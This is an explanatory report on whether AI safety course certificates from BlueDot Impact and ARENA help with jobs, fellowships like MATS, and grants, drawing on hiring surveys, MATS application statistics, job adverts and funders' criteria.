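# Do AI safety course certificates matter to employers and grantmakers?

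## What the courses involve and what a certificate shows

AI safety courses are short programmes for people who want to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, through technical research or policy. The best-known provider, BlueDot Impact, is a non-profit that offers free online courses, which more than 10,000 people have taken. Many graduates list the course when they apply for a job, a research fellowship or a grant, but the certificate itself appears to matter little to employers and grantmakers. When a course does help, it seems to be because of what the participant learned, whom they met and what work they can show afterwards.

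### The programmes

Most people at BlueDot start with an introduction to where AI development is heading and what anyone could do about it. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), this course takes 25 hours, either in five days or over five weeks. For each of the five units, participants do about three hours of reading and writing, then join around eight peers and a facilitator in a two-hour video call. *Technical AI Safety* follows the same pattern over 30 hours and is for people who already know the basics of how developers train a language model. *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours. All three courses are free.

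BlueDot Impact can appear on a CV under several names. According to its *About us* page, it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. The course was then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and it kept that name when it moved to BlueDot Impact for the early 2023 round. In June 2023, BlueDot Impact renamed the course website AI Safety Fundamentals. It later merged that site into its own, where earlier graduates keep their certificates.

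ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) requires much more. It is a full-time, in-person bootcamp, and its eighth round ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ways of testing models, followed by a week on a project of their own. Applicants had to pass a coding test and interviews. ARENA received 571 applications and made either 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both figures), an acceptance rate of 5 or 6 percent. Twenty-six people finished, twelve of whom held or were working towards a doctorate.

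Evidence about fellowships does not apply to courses, because a fellow spends some months on research under a mentor, usually with funding. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Pivotal Research's programme lasts nine weeks and typically ends in a paper or a policy brief. Fellowships are also hard to get into. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post by one fellowship's organisers, gives their own acceptance rate as 3.5% and describes rates under 5% as very common in AI safety.

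Even applying to a competitive programme takes a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, one candidate, yeedrag (2025), recorded spending 22 hours on a single MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on forms for particular research streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test (a sample task that a programme sets its applicants). That is nearly as long as the whole AGI Strategy course. The application also required two references and did not lead to an offer. BlueDot Impact itself distinguishes its courses from such programmes, listing MATS and ARENA among the competitive programmes that its technical course should prepare people for.

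### What "completed" means

Participants who complete AGI Strategy receive a digital certificate, which BlueDot Impact suggests they share on LinkedIn or with employers. The course page does not explain what counts as completing the course. The closest rule is from BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a five-day course that last ran in February 2025. To receive a certificate, participants had to attend all five group discussions and complete the required readings and exercises. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track* had much the same rule. There was no exam, and no minimum standard for the exercises.

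Attendance rules have been somewhat flexible. An older BlueDot Impact document, *Policies*, required participants to attend every discussion but let them switch to another group for a week. Participants who missed discussions risked a written warning and, in very rare cases, removal.

BlueDot has graded work in the past, though mainly in a part of the course that it now runs separately. Adam Jones, then on its staff, reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) that participants marked their own comprehension exercises, while judges scored the final projects on a rubric. Half of the participants submitted a project, and the judges rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality. So about 28% of participants produced a project that the judges rated highly, which would interest an employer far more than attendance would.

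BlueDot Impact's older *AI Governance Course* offered one certificate after eight weeks of reading and discussion, before the four-week project began, and another for submitting a project. The organization now runs the technical project as a separate course, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which takes 25 hours and ends in a published write-up. In AGI Strategy, BlueDot Impact marks even the one-page plan in the final unit as optional.

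On this evidence, a BlueDot certificate shows that someone was accepted after applying, attended and did the exercises, but not how skilled they are. It is easy to verify because BlueDot Impact gives each certificate its own public page. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* (Baldwin, 2026), on a graduate's website, displays a certificate with an issue date and an ID number.

A recruiter would also need to check which course the certificate is for. BlueDot's self-paced introduction, The Future of AI, takes two hours at most and has no discussion group, but it also offers a certificate. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* invites people who have completed all the exercises to download the certificate to "show you're taking AI seriously".

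Other organisations ask for a piece of work. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) publishes a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, and helps other groups teach from it. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists the common requirements for a certificate as attendance at 80% or more of sessions, active participation, and a final project or equivalent contribution, though the details vary by provider. In Argentina, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, from the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), requires seven of nine discussion sessions and a final project. The course runs for 13 weeks, with two and a half hours in person and two or three hours of preparation each week. It is an unofficial course that uses BlueDot's curriculum and a name BlueDot used to use. An applicant who lists "AI Safety Fundamentals" could therefore have taken either course, and the BAISH version may well have required more work.

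BlueDot Impact gives its certificates to official cohorts, whose members must all pass its usual application review. It also lets anyone run an independent version of the curriculum under their own brand, but people who study the curriculum with a local group do not get BlueDot's certificate.

It is unclear whether ARENA issues a certificate, but one would matter little, because an employer who knows the bootcamp will mostly care that the applicant passed the coding test and the interviews, then spent five weeks programming.

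### Four routes from a course to a job

Suppose someone takes a course and starts work at a safety organisation six months later. The course and the job could be connected in at least four ways, only one of which involves the certificate.

The most obvious benefit of the courses is learning. ARENA's participants rated their competence in testing language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the bootcamp and 7.3 after it. They also guessed that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks. These are self-assessments, and there was no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, but five weeks of full-time practice very likely taught them something. People can also learn from BlueDot's material without a place on the course, because the readings are online for everyone.

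Courses also select their participants. According to *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applications and wants people who are already applying for roles, going to events, building things and writing. People who were applying for jobs before a course will tend to have jobs after it. In ARENA's figures, six of 26 participants left with full-time safety jobs lined up, and all six had their offers before the bootcamp began. Readers therefore can't tell from a list of graduates' current employers how much was due to the course and how much to selection.

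Contacts are a third route. BlueDot Impact looks for promising people during its technical course and introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leaders. Under its older policies, BlueDot reported that employers were asking who was taking the course, and it offered to share participants' application data with them if the participants agreed. Employers were to use the data only in an applicant's favour. An employer could therefore hear of someone before they had a certificate.

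Finally, a recruiter may see the course on a CV and think better of the applicant. The certificate then works as a signal, an observable fact from which a selector infers something harder to see, such as ability or motivation. This is the route people have in mind when they ask whether a certificate is worth having.

Someone who mainly needs the knowledge can read the curriculum at home, but a live course is more useful for someone who needs contacts, as long as they talk to people there. Neither has much reason to worry about the certificate.

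### When a credential tells an employer something

A credential is evidence of a quality only if something makes people who lack that quality less likely to get the credential than people who have it.

The time a course takes can make its certificate informative if it deters the people an employer wants to avoid more than it deters others. Twenty-five hours of reading about AI risk is a chore unless you care about the subject, so finishing the course is evidence of motivation. It is weak evidence of skill, since a bad programmer can sit through a discussion as easily as a good one. A certificate can also be informative if the course rejects weak applicants or fails weak participants. Without any of these filters, anyone who wants the certificate can get it, and a recruiter can infer only that the applicant wanted it.

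An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A thousand people apply for a job, of whom 200 are good and 800 are weak. A recruiter who knows nothing else has a 20% chance of picking a good one. A common credential is held by 60% of the good applicants and 50% of the weak ones. A rare credential is held by 30% of the good applicants and 3% of the weak ones.

| Invented example | Good applicants with it | Weak applicants with it | Chance that a holder is good | Chance that a non-holder is good |
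|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common credential | 120 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 23% | 17% |
| Rare credential | 60 of 200 | 24 of 800 | 71% | 15% |

The common credential raises the recruiter's estimate that an applicant is good from 20% to 23%, too small a change to be much use. The rare one raises it to 71%. The result depends on the ratio between the share of good applicants who hold the credential and the share of other applicants who do. That ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2, for the common credential and 30 to 3, or 10, for the rare one. A recruiter who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that an applicant is good multiplies those odds by the ratio. This gives 0.3 to 1 for the common credential and 2.5 to 1 for the rare one, which are the 23% and 71% in the table.

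The common credential is nearly useless, even though twice as many good applicants hold it as hold the rare one. As the last column shows, lacking the rare credential lowers an applicant's chance of being good only from 20% to 15%, because most good applicants lack it too. A recruiter who required it would reject 140 of the 200 good applicants.

Nobody can read the real percentages for BlueDot's certificate off a course page, but the course design gives some idea of them. BlueDot does filter applicants at entry, judging them on effort, agency and clarity in a written application. It tells prospective applicants, "We don't care about your CV." In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot acknowledges that it probably rejected some people it should have taken. That is unfair to them but does limited damage to the signal, since the rare credential in the example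 works despite missing 70% of the good applicants. Letting in many weak applicants ruins a credential, and after entry BlueDot seems to have little that would stop a weak participant who keeps turning up from getting the certificate.

So the certificate should be some evidence that the holder is motivated and familiar with AI safety's arguments, organisations and open problems, but only faint evidence that they can write code or do research. BlueDot's first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. If the thousands who followed include a larger share of weak applicants, the certificate is weaker evidence now than it was then.

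A place at ARENA is much closer to the rare credential, because applicants first have to pass a coding test and interviews. Getting in would be some evidence of ability even if the five weeks taught nothing. But how much any credential adds depends on what the employer will find out anyway, and a work test shows a candidate's skill more directly than either programme can.

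## What hiring managers say they look for

People who hire for AI safety organisations often recommend courses, but mainly as a way to learn about the field. When they explain how they choose between applicants, they cite past work and trusted colleagues' opinions of the person. None of the three main studies reports a question specifically about certificates, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how much certificates matter.

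### Courses as preparation

The best evidence in favour of courses comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Its *Survey results*, published in September 2025, reports responses from 38 people running leading AI safety organisations. When asked how people could prepare for jobs in the field, they named BlueDot's courses more often than any other programme. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, came second and MATS third, followed by fellowships from the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA:AI in Cambridge and Pivotal Research.

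Several leaders also said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give someone enough AI safety context to be hired for roles outside technical research, if they are talented or already have one to three years of relevant experience. Context here means familiarity with the field's arguments, organisations and open problems. On this view, a good operations manager who knows nothing about AI safety could be ready to apply after 25 hours of study, because they already have the skills for the job and need only the background that the course supplies.

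The ranking is harder to interpret, partly because 80,000 Hours published no counts. BlueDot may have led by one mention or by twenty, and "several" may mean three people. BlueDot's courses are also free and widely taken, so they come to mind easily. They rank above MATS, but employers probably don't prefer a course graduate to someone who has spent months on research under a MATS mentor. A leader who recommends a course to newcomers may still ignore it on a CV.

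The same leaders strongly urged people to work in public by sharing projects, writing posts or making videos. 80,000 Hours said employers need to know whether applicants can do the work and whether they are proactive and reasonable. A published project gives employers evidence on both points, while a certificate of attendance does not.

The leaders surveyed had trouble finding potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field. Someone who already has one of the rarer skills may gain the most from a course, because AI safety context may be all they lack and a course is a quick way to get it.

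### Why a trusted colleague's opinion counts for so much

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said the strongest hiring signal was having worked directly with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. They considered this much more informative than credentials or interviews, and more informative even than publications.

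John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, traced this preference to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few junior people before the quality drops. Organisations with money to hire may therefore have nobody to train a new employee, so they look for people who can work well from the start with little help. A bad hire also uses up supervision that someone else needed.

An ordinary reference does not help employers much because, as one interviewee complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". An AI safety researcher who has supervised many people can compare a candidate with the others, and the employer may know from experience how far to trust that researcher's praise. Some interviewees wanted fellowships to provide structured mentor evaluations of qualities such as research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed and independence.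 A certificate that included these evaluations would be useful to employers.

A short course can't produce an evaluation like this. A BlueDot facilitator spends only about ten hours with a whole group and sees its members discuss readings. Some employers MATS Research interviewed thought even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

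AI has made employers more demanding. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents took over coding entire features. Experienced engineers notice and fix an agent's badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and to put more weight on research taste and strategic judgement. AI agents have improved a great deal since those interviews, so employers are probably even more demanding now.

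MATS has a stake in these findings because its fellowship offers the long observation by a known mentor that employers reportedly want. Teichman described the results as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, and few of the interviews concerned governance. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any small field with more beginners than people to teach them.

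### What a finished project tells an employer

Employers who do not know an applicant seem to value past work above other evidence. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (Hobbhahn, 2023) is an early and unusually detailed account of hiring. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had applied for AI safety jobs in 2022 and reached several final rounds without getting an offer. By the time he wrote the account in 2023, he had conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year as an employer.

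Hobbhahn asked readers to imagine two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Both have a decent background in machine learning, care about the organisation's mission and have interesting ideas. Candidate B has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Hobbhahn thought those three months made a huge difference, even though they are short compared with the five or so years of education both candidates have, because the employer can look at B's code instead of guessing how good B is. B also finished the project and wrote it up, which is evidence of productivity and persistence. And since B is applying to do more of the same work, B probably enjoyed it.

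The best argument for a BlueDot certificate is that it shows motivation, but three months of voluntary research shows far more. The certificate therefore adds little for an applicant who has a good project, and while it may help an applicant who has none, it would help less than a project would.

Hobbhahn put less weight on connections than the people MATS later interviewed did. He thought that a network helps a little but can't replace skill, and that hiring in the field is mostly meritocratic. Part of his evidence was that he agreed with the choice whenever he learned who had got a job he wanted. But nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done, so a process can look fairer than it is. His disagreement with the MATS interviewees is also smaller than it seems, because a good supervisor's endorsement is valuable mostly as evidence of skill.

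Neel, a commenter who selects fellows for MATS, objected to Hobbhahn's original advice that people rejected before an interview "clearly aren't there yet". He found CV screening very noisy and said it was easy to favour applicants with recognisable credentials. His application process included a ten-hour work task, and he learned so much more from it than from CVs that he accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper and turned down others who looked good. A certificate is therefore most likely to help, if it helps at all, at the first screening, when the recruiter knows least about the applicant. Hobbhahn guessed that most technology companies working on AI safety received more than 100 applications per position, so the first screening eliminates most people.

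Anthropic similarly advises applicants, on its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*, to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their CV. About half of its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning, although about half have doctorates. Companies naturally present themselves as open-minded on recruitment pages, but the CV advice is specific enough to be useful.

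The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does count some training in an applicant's favour. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, for a team that works on model transparency, describes earlier mentorship or training in technical AI safety as a useful signal for research scientists, though not a requirement. The advert's example is MATS, however, which involves far more supervised research than a discussion course.

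### BlueDot's two claims

BlueDot has made two claims about employers that seem to be in tension. It says that employers see its AGI Strategy course as "a strong signal of motivation", and that most AI safety organisations "are not credentialist".

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Few applicants have five years of experience in AI safety, so the managers also looked for a strong record on similar projects elsewhere, either a long career or a few impressive projects. Motivation mattered partly because their organisations, which had fewer than 50 staff, could not match the salaries of large technology companies and needed people who wanted the job for other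 reasons.

The second claim comes from BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, which advises graduates of its technical course. BlueDot reports that hiring managers in government, non-profits and leading AI companies all said an excellent project is one of the strongest signals. It recommends a project to graduates who can code but keep missing out on research and engineering roles, even with the course on their CVs.

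An employer may not care about degrees or years of experience and still want some sign that an applicant takes AI risk seriously. A course can provide that sign, while a project shows whether the applicant can do the job. BlueDot selects for commitment, which may make that sign a little stronger, but an applicant who has, for example, organised a reading group can tell the employer so directly.

The word "strong" is harder to accept, because BlueDot uses it in a closing paragraph that invites readers to apply for the course, and quotes no employer saying it. The managers reportedly wanted someone who could explain in their own words why the work matters and who had ideally made career choices to match. Leaving a well-paid job is a much bigger sacrifice than 25 or 30 hours of reading and discussion, and better evidence of a person's priorities. The course may well help people explain their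 reasons, but they could show that in an interview without a certificate.

BlueDot has an interest in the claim about projects too, since the same page advertises its Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. But Hobbhahn, Anthropic and the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also recommended showing work. BlueDot is the only source here for the claim that the course is a strong signal of motivation.

### Should people stop taking courses?

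Some people in the field think newcomers take too many courses. Joe Rogero, a writer and editor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk non-profit, often hears from people asking which course to take next. In *We do not live by course alone*, Rogero (2026) says the usual reply is "None; go do stuff instead." He advises people to choose a topic that suits them, set a deadline a few weeks away and publish the result, which they can show to a fellowship or an employer. He does not present this as a hiring manager's view, but he knows the courses well because he used to be a teaching fellow for BlueDot (MIRI, *Joe Rogero*).

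Rogero's example of a good project is a short policy memo on how public information could help enforce the European Union's AI Act, which took about a month of part-time work. The memo was the final project for an AI safety course, so it is a rather good argument for choosing a course that ends in a piece of work, rather than for avoiding courses altogether. Rogero's complaint applies best to people who have already finished one or two introductory courses and are looking for another.

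A commenter called Mahdi, who reported 22 years in the technology industry, raised two objections. The first was that projects take time, and people without savings or spare hours can't do much unpaid work. The second was that a few organisations control the money and opportunities in AI safety and ignore outsiders who have no "badge" from them, so an outsider has little reason to spend weeks on work that nobody will read.

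Rogero largely conceded the point about time. He agreed that success takes spare capacity, savings and a lot of luck, and said that people who are barely getting by should not force themselves. He disagreed about badges, mentioning that he had once taken direction from a high school dropout. That is a single anecdote, but Mahdi gave no example of an AI safety organisation dismissing good work.

The MATS interviews partly support Mahdi. If a colleague's endorsement outweighs even a publication, an unknown person with a good paper is at a disadvantage. This does not make a course certificate more valuable, because insiders trust the endorsement of a respected person who has seen the candidate work, not a certificate.

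One way to arrange that is to help with an existing project. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends finding people who already work on an important problem and offering them specific help. Its author started moving into AI safety in March 2025 and spent most of the first seven months applying for jobs and fellowships. Plex, who contributed to the post, would much rather take on someone who has spent a few months trying to build useful things, even unsuccessfully, than someone who has spent the time on applications. Plex once handed over the organisation that runs the resources on aisafety.com to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while.

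This route has the same drawback Mahdi pointed out, and the post is explicitly for people with a financial safety net. Several commenters warned against leaving a job for it, and one suggested most people could find four to eight hours a week alongside paid work. At that rate, a 25-hour course or a small project takes three to six weeks. The course is probably the better use of the first month for someone new to the subject, since it is hard to choose a useful project without knowing the field. After that, a second introductory course takes time the person could spend producing work to show.

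### Differences between roles

A course is least likely to be enough for technical research, the one area that the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours excluded. Research taste was perhaps the most important skill employers described to MATS Research, and one of the hardest to find. People mostly develop it by doing research, ideally with someone who can tell them when a question isn't worth pursuing.

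Engineering jobs depend heavily on experience building software. The engineers BlueDot described had written high-quality code at demanding companies and could turn vague requirements into working systems. At small organisations, an engineer like this with no background in AI safety might well benefit from a course. A course would help less at the largest AI companies. These companies separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products, and they fill the product jobs largely with engineers they already employ.

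Policy employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that people learn much of this only by working in an institution. These employers valued direct involvement in policymaking far above a policy project done alone, which weakens Rogero's advice for people seeking policy jobs. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* wrote that lobbying without the right network, skills and credentials is difficult and can do harm. Candidates may not need much experience, though, since the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years was plenty.

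Formal qualifications matter more in policy than elsewhere in the field. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published material on AI safety hiring and noted that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. No AI safety course can substitute for these. Żurek also found almost nothing public and up to date about what governance organisations need, so advice on policy jobs is less certain than advice on research jobs.

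According to Żurek, organisations can usually hire operations staff for finance and legal work from outside AI safety, but people who manage programmes or recruitment generally need to understand the field. A course seems most useful for an experienced manager who wants to run programmes or recruitment. Żurek thought that fieldbuilding, which includes running fellowships and advising donors, requires a lot of knowledge that people can't get from reading groups. That conflicts somewhat with the leaders who said a course could be enough. For most operations jobs, the leaders' view probably deserves more weight, because they have hired people, whereas Żurek had been in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS. But Żurek is probably right about fieldbuilding, where the job is largely to know who is doing what and whether the work is any good.

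Few fellowships are also open to generalists, because most select for research skills. Żurek concluded that personal connections are generalists' most promising way into a first job. A discussion course is a reasonable place to start making them, although the other participants are often looking for jobs themselves.

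## What application data, job adverts and grant criteria show

Selectors' choices mostly match what they say. Among applicants to the MATS fellowship, skill predicted fairly well whom mentors wanted, while the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had tried predicted almost nothing. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot, which both fund people moving into the field, don't require a course, although BlueDot says its own course participants are more likely to get one of its smaller grants.

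### Whom MATS mentors wanted

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers. Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model removed about 10% of them for clearly falling short. A language model then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and 804 advanced to the final stage, mainly based on that score. They applied to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. Only 189 applicants were on at least one mentor's list.

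MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these 189 people with everyone else, using a measure called AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with a tie counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

Applicants ticked boxes on the form for the kinds of AI safety activity they had done, such as a structured course or a research programme. The number of boxes ticked had an AUC of 0.525 (95% interval 0.501 to 0.547), barely better than chance (0.5). Years of involvement had a somewhat higher AUC of 0.597, though only 1,235 applicants gave an answer MATS could use.

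MATS also asked applicants to put AI risks in order of importance and scored how closely their order matched a reference list. The score was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.646. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

The skill score did best, as MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports.

| Predictor | AUC, all applicants | AUC, finalists on the empirical track |
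|---|---|---|
| Kinds of AI safety activity | 0.525 | 0.518 |
| Years of involvement | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Ordering of AI risks | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Research and technical skill score | 0.712 | 0.678 |

The empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models, attracted about three quarters of applicants. Its finalists provide the fairer comparison because the skill score helped decide who became a finalist. Applicants with low scores rarely reached a mentor, which makes the score look more predictive in the full pool than it is. The same effect inflates the score's AUC of 0.823 on the empirical track as a whole.

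Counting an applicant's activities did not improve predictions once MATS had their skill score. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the count changed the AUC from 0.678 to 0.676. When MATS fitted the score's weights to the data in *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, relevant research skills got 57% of the weight and mathematics got 23%, and a discussion course teaches neither.

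A course might well help with the risk question by covering the arguments about which risks matter most, though that benefit would come from the learning, not the certificate. People who already shared MATS's priorities would also score well without any course, so the result doesn't show that courses improved anyone's chances.

### How much this says about courses

MATS couldn't test BlueDot and ARENA separately because the follow-up questions on its form were swapped. People who ticked "structured course" were asked about research programmes, and people who ticked "research program" were asked about courses. The course and programme names they gave are unreliable unless they ticked both.

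The count is also crude. Someone who has taken four courses ticks the same box as someone who has taken one, and a year of research counts the same as a reading group. The total could still come out near 0.5 if research programmes helped applicants and courses did nothing, or put mentors off slightly.

A low AUC also doesn't rule out a rare credential being very informative about the few people who have it. Suppose 3% of ranked applicants and 0.3% of unranked ones had attended ARENA. An ARENA graduate's odds of being ranked would then be ten times those of applicants in general, but the AUC would be only 0.51 because so few applicants had attended. The MATS result is therefore much better evidence against the predictive value of common experience, such as an introductory course, than against that of ARENA.

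Even for introductory courses, the evidence is about a research fellowship. An employer hiring a programme manager can't use a research score and may care more about whether the applicant knows the field.

Mentors seemed to favour applicants whom someone in the field could vouch for. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of the others. That fits what hiring managers told MATS Research about trusted colleagues. But most applicants with such a referee had presumably worked in the field, so they may simply have been better researchers.

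Training probably helped a lot in one small example. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor. At least one mentor ranked 13 of them, including eight of the 14 whose skill scores were too low to pass the second stage. Nanda runs his own selection process, so he may have picked many of them himself. If so, they got in because the person choosing had already seen them work.

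Mentors' choices do not reliably predict who will do well. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from the application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but not how mentors later rated those fellows. Courses may therefore make people better fellows without making mentors more likely to choose them.

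MATS may stop asking for the list of activities. Its overview of the analysis (MATS, 2026) calls the question "probably not pulling its weight" and suggests replacing it with one about depth, such as what applicants have built, published or contributed. An applicant whose only involvement is a discussion course would have little to write in response.

### What job adverts ask for

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 adverts for work in AI safety and security. The board labels each job with the main skills it needs. Research was the most common, on 43% of adverts, followed by policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, and operations and information security on about 19% each. At the large AI companies, information security, which a 25-hour introduction to AI safety does not teach, was the most common skill, on 49% of 645 adverts.

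These labels describe skills but omit credentials, so finding out how often employers mention courses requires reading the adverts. Three adverts from 2026 give some idea, though they are far too few to represent the field.

At the end of June, Anthropic's alignment team advertised for researchers and engineers (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, 2026). The team wanted significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, and "some familiarity with technical AI safety research". A course could provide the familiarity but not the experience, which is harder to get and was listed first.

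The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June, is the one that counts training such as MATS in an applicant's favour. The institute also asked for a public track record of good work and accepted blog posts as well as technical publications. That is encouraging for newcomers, because a course participant can publish a blog post within weeks, while a paper usually takes months.

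The advert most favourable to courses comes from EA Funds, a grantmaker that wanted an associate programme officer to help it choose AI grants. The two qualities it cared about most were initiative and knowing the AI landscape well enough to have one's own views on it. BlueDot's courses could help with the second.

Adverts show only what employers choose to write down. A recruiter with 300 CVs may use a BlueDot course as a tiebreaker without mentioning it in the advert, or may ignore the MATS experience that the employer praised there.

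### What grantmakers ask for

Grants matter to course graduates because many people can't afford to spend months on a project without pay. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of career exploration. *Career development and transition funding* does not list taking a course among the funder's criteria. The funder looks for people who have thought deeply about catastrophic risks, have the skills to contribute, and can explain in reasonable detail how the money would help. It also prefers people who can't get enough funding elsewhere.

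Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, with a budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. They could list a course on the CV, but it would probably help them more in writing the proposal and personal statement. It is hard to explain how a career could reduce the risks from AI without knowing what people in the field already do.

Coefficient Giving will consider paying for applicants to take online courses, which suggests that it doesn't expect them to have finished the courses already. Only one of its four profiles of past recipients mentions an AI safety course. That recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to change careers after a BlueDot course. The grant helped pay for a master's degree in machine learning, after which she did research at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the UK AI Security Institute.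 The course seems to have mattered a great deal to her because it changed what she wanted to do, but by the time the institute hired her, she also had a degree and a published paper.

BlueDot's graduates may have had another advantage since May 2026, when Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while making the final decisions itself. A BlueDot reviewer might remember a strong participant, and would at least know what the course involved.

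The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, is closing. EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which typically gives early-stage projects $10,000 to $150,000. The criteria in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* do not include a course requirement. The fund does support training for researchers, but EA Funds thinks the field has plenty of ways to train people, including courses, and too few new organisations for them to work in. The fund therefore suits someone with a project plan better than someone who wants to keep studying.

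In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the old fund's managers said they wanted to preserve a place where people could apply "without needing an introduction". Such a place is useful to people outside the main AI safety hubs, who are the least likely to have a referee that employers know.

BlueDot is the only one of these funders that openly links its own courses to an applicant's chances of getting a grant. It says people are "more likely" to receive one of its Rapid Grants if they are a participant, graduate or facilitator of one of its courses, or an active member of the AI safety or biosecurity community. The grants provide up to $20,000 for research, computing costs, events or travel. The application takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days.

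That could mean BlueDot prefers these people, or only that they tend to send better applications. Either way, the certificate is not the deciding factor, because the list includes people still taking a course and people who have never taken one.

BlueDot's Rapid Grants used to be much more closely tied to its courses. BlueDot at first restricted the programme to current course participants and facilitators. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, by BlueDot, says the first 77 grants went mostly to these two groups and averaged around $650. BlueDot has now made more than 1,300 Rapid Grants, averaging a little over $3,000, and its *Grants* page says nobody needs to have taken a course to apply for any of its funding.

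BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* give between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to move into the field full-time. BlueDot had made 84 grants, averaging about $63,000, by the time it published the current criteria. It wants evidence that applicants are "already moving", such as recent research, writing or organising, and asks for links to their best work. People without a work sample can still apply if they have other evidence of ability. An earlier version of the grants page shows that the programme was once meant for BlueDot's own network, but it no longer is.

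BlueDot is strictest about evidence of work when it awards the most money. Its small grants are probably the best way to turn a course into something an employer would value. A few hundred dollars covers the computing time for a modest experiment, and a graduate who publishes the results has a project to show.

### An experiment with certificates

None of this shows the effect of a certificate by itself, because people who have one differ in other ways from people who don't. The best evidence on that comes from outside AI safety, in an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had earned certificates on Coursera, an online course platform. About nine in ten lived in developing countries. A randomly chosen half of the participants got a reminder to put their certificate on LinkedIn and an easier way to do it.

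Everyone in the experiment had already finished a course, so the two groups had learned the same things on average and had passed the same selection. The only intended difference was whether employers could see the certificate, which makes the experiment directly relevant to someone deciding whether to list a course on a CV.

The researchers could follow the careers of about 37,000 people through LinkedIn. In the group without the reminder, 17.3% reported a new job over the following months. The reminder raised this by 1.0 percentage point, or about 6%. For jobs in technology or management, the fields closest to what people had studied, it raised the share by 1.2 points from 12.7%. Both effects are small but statistically significant.

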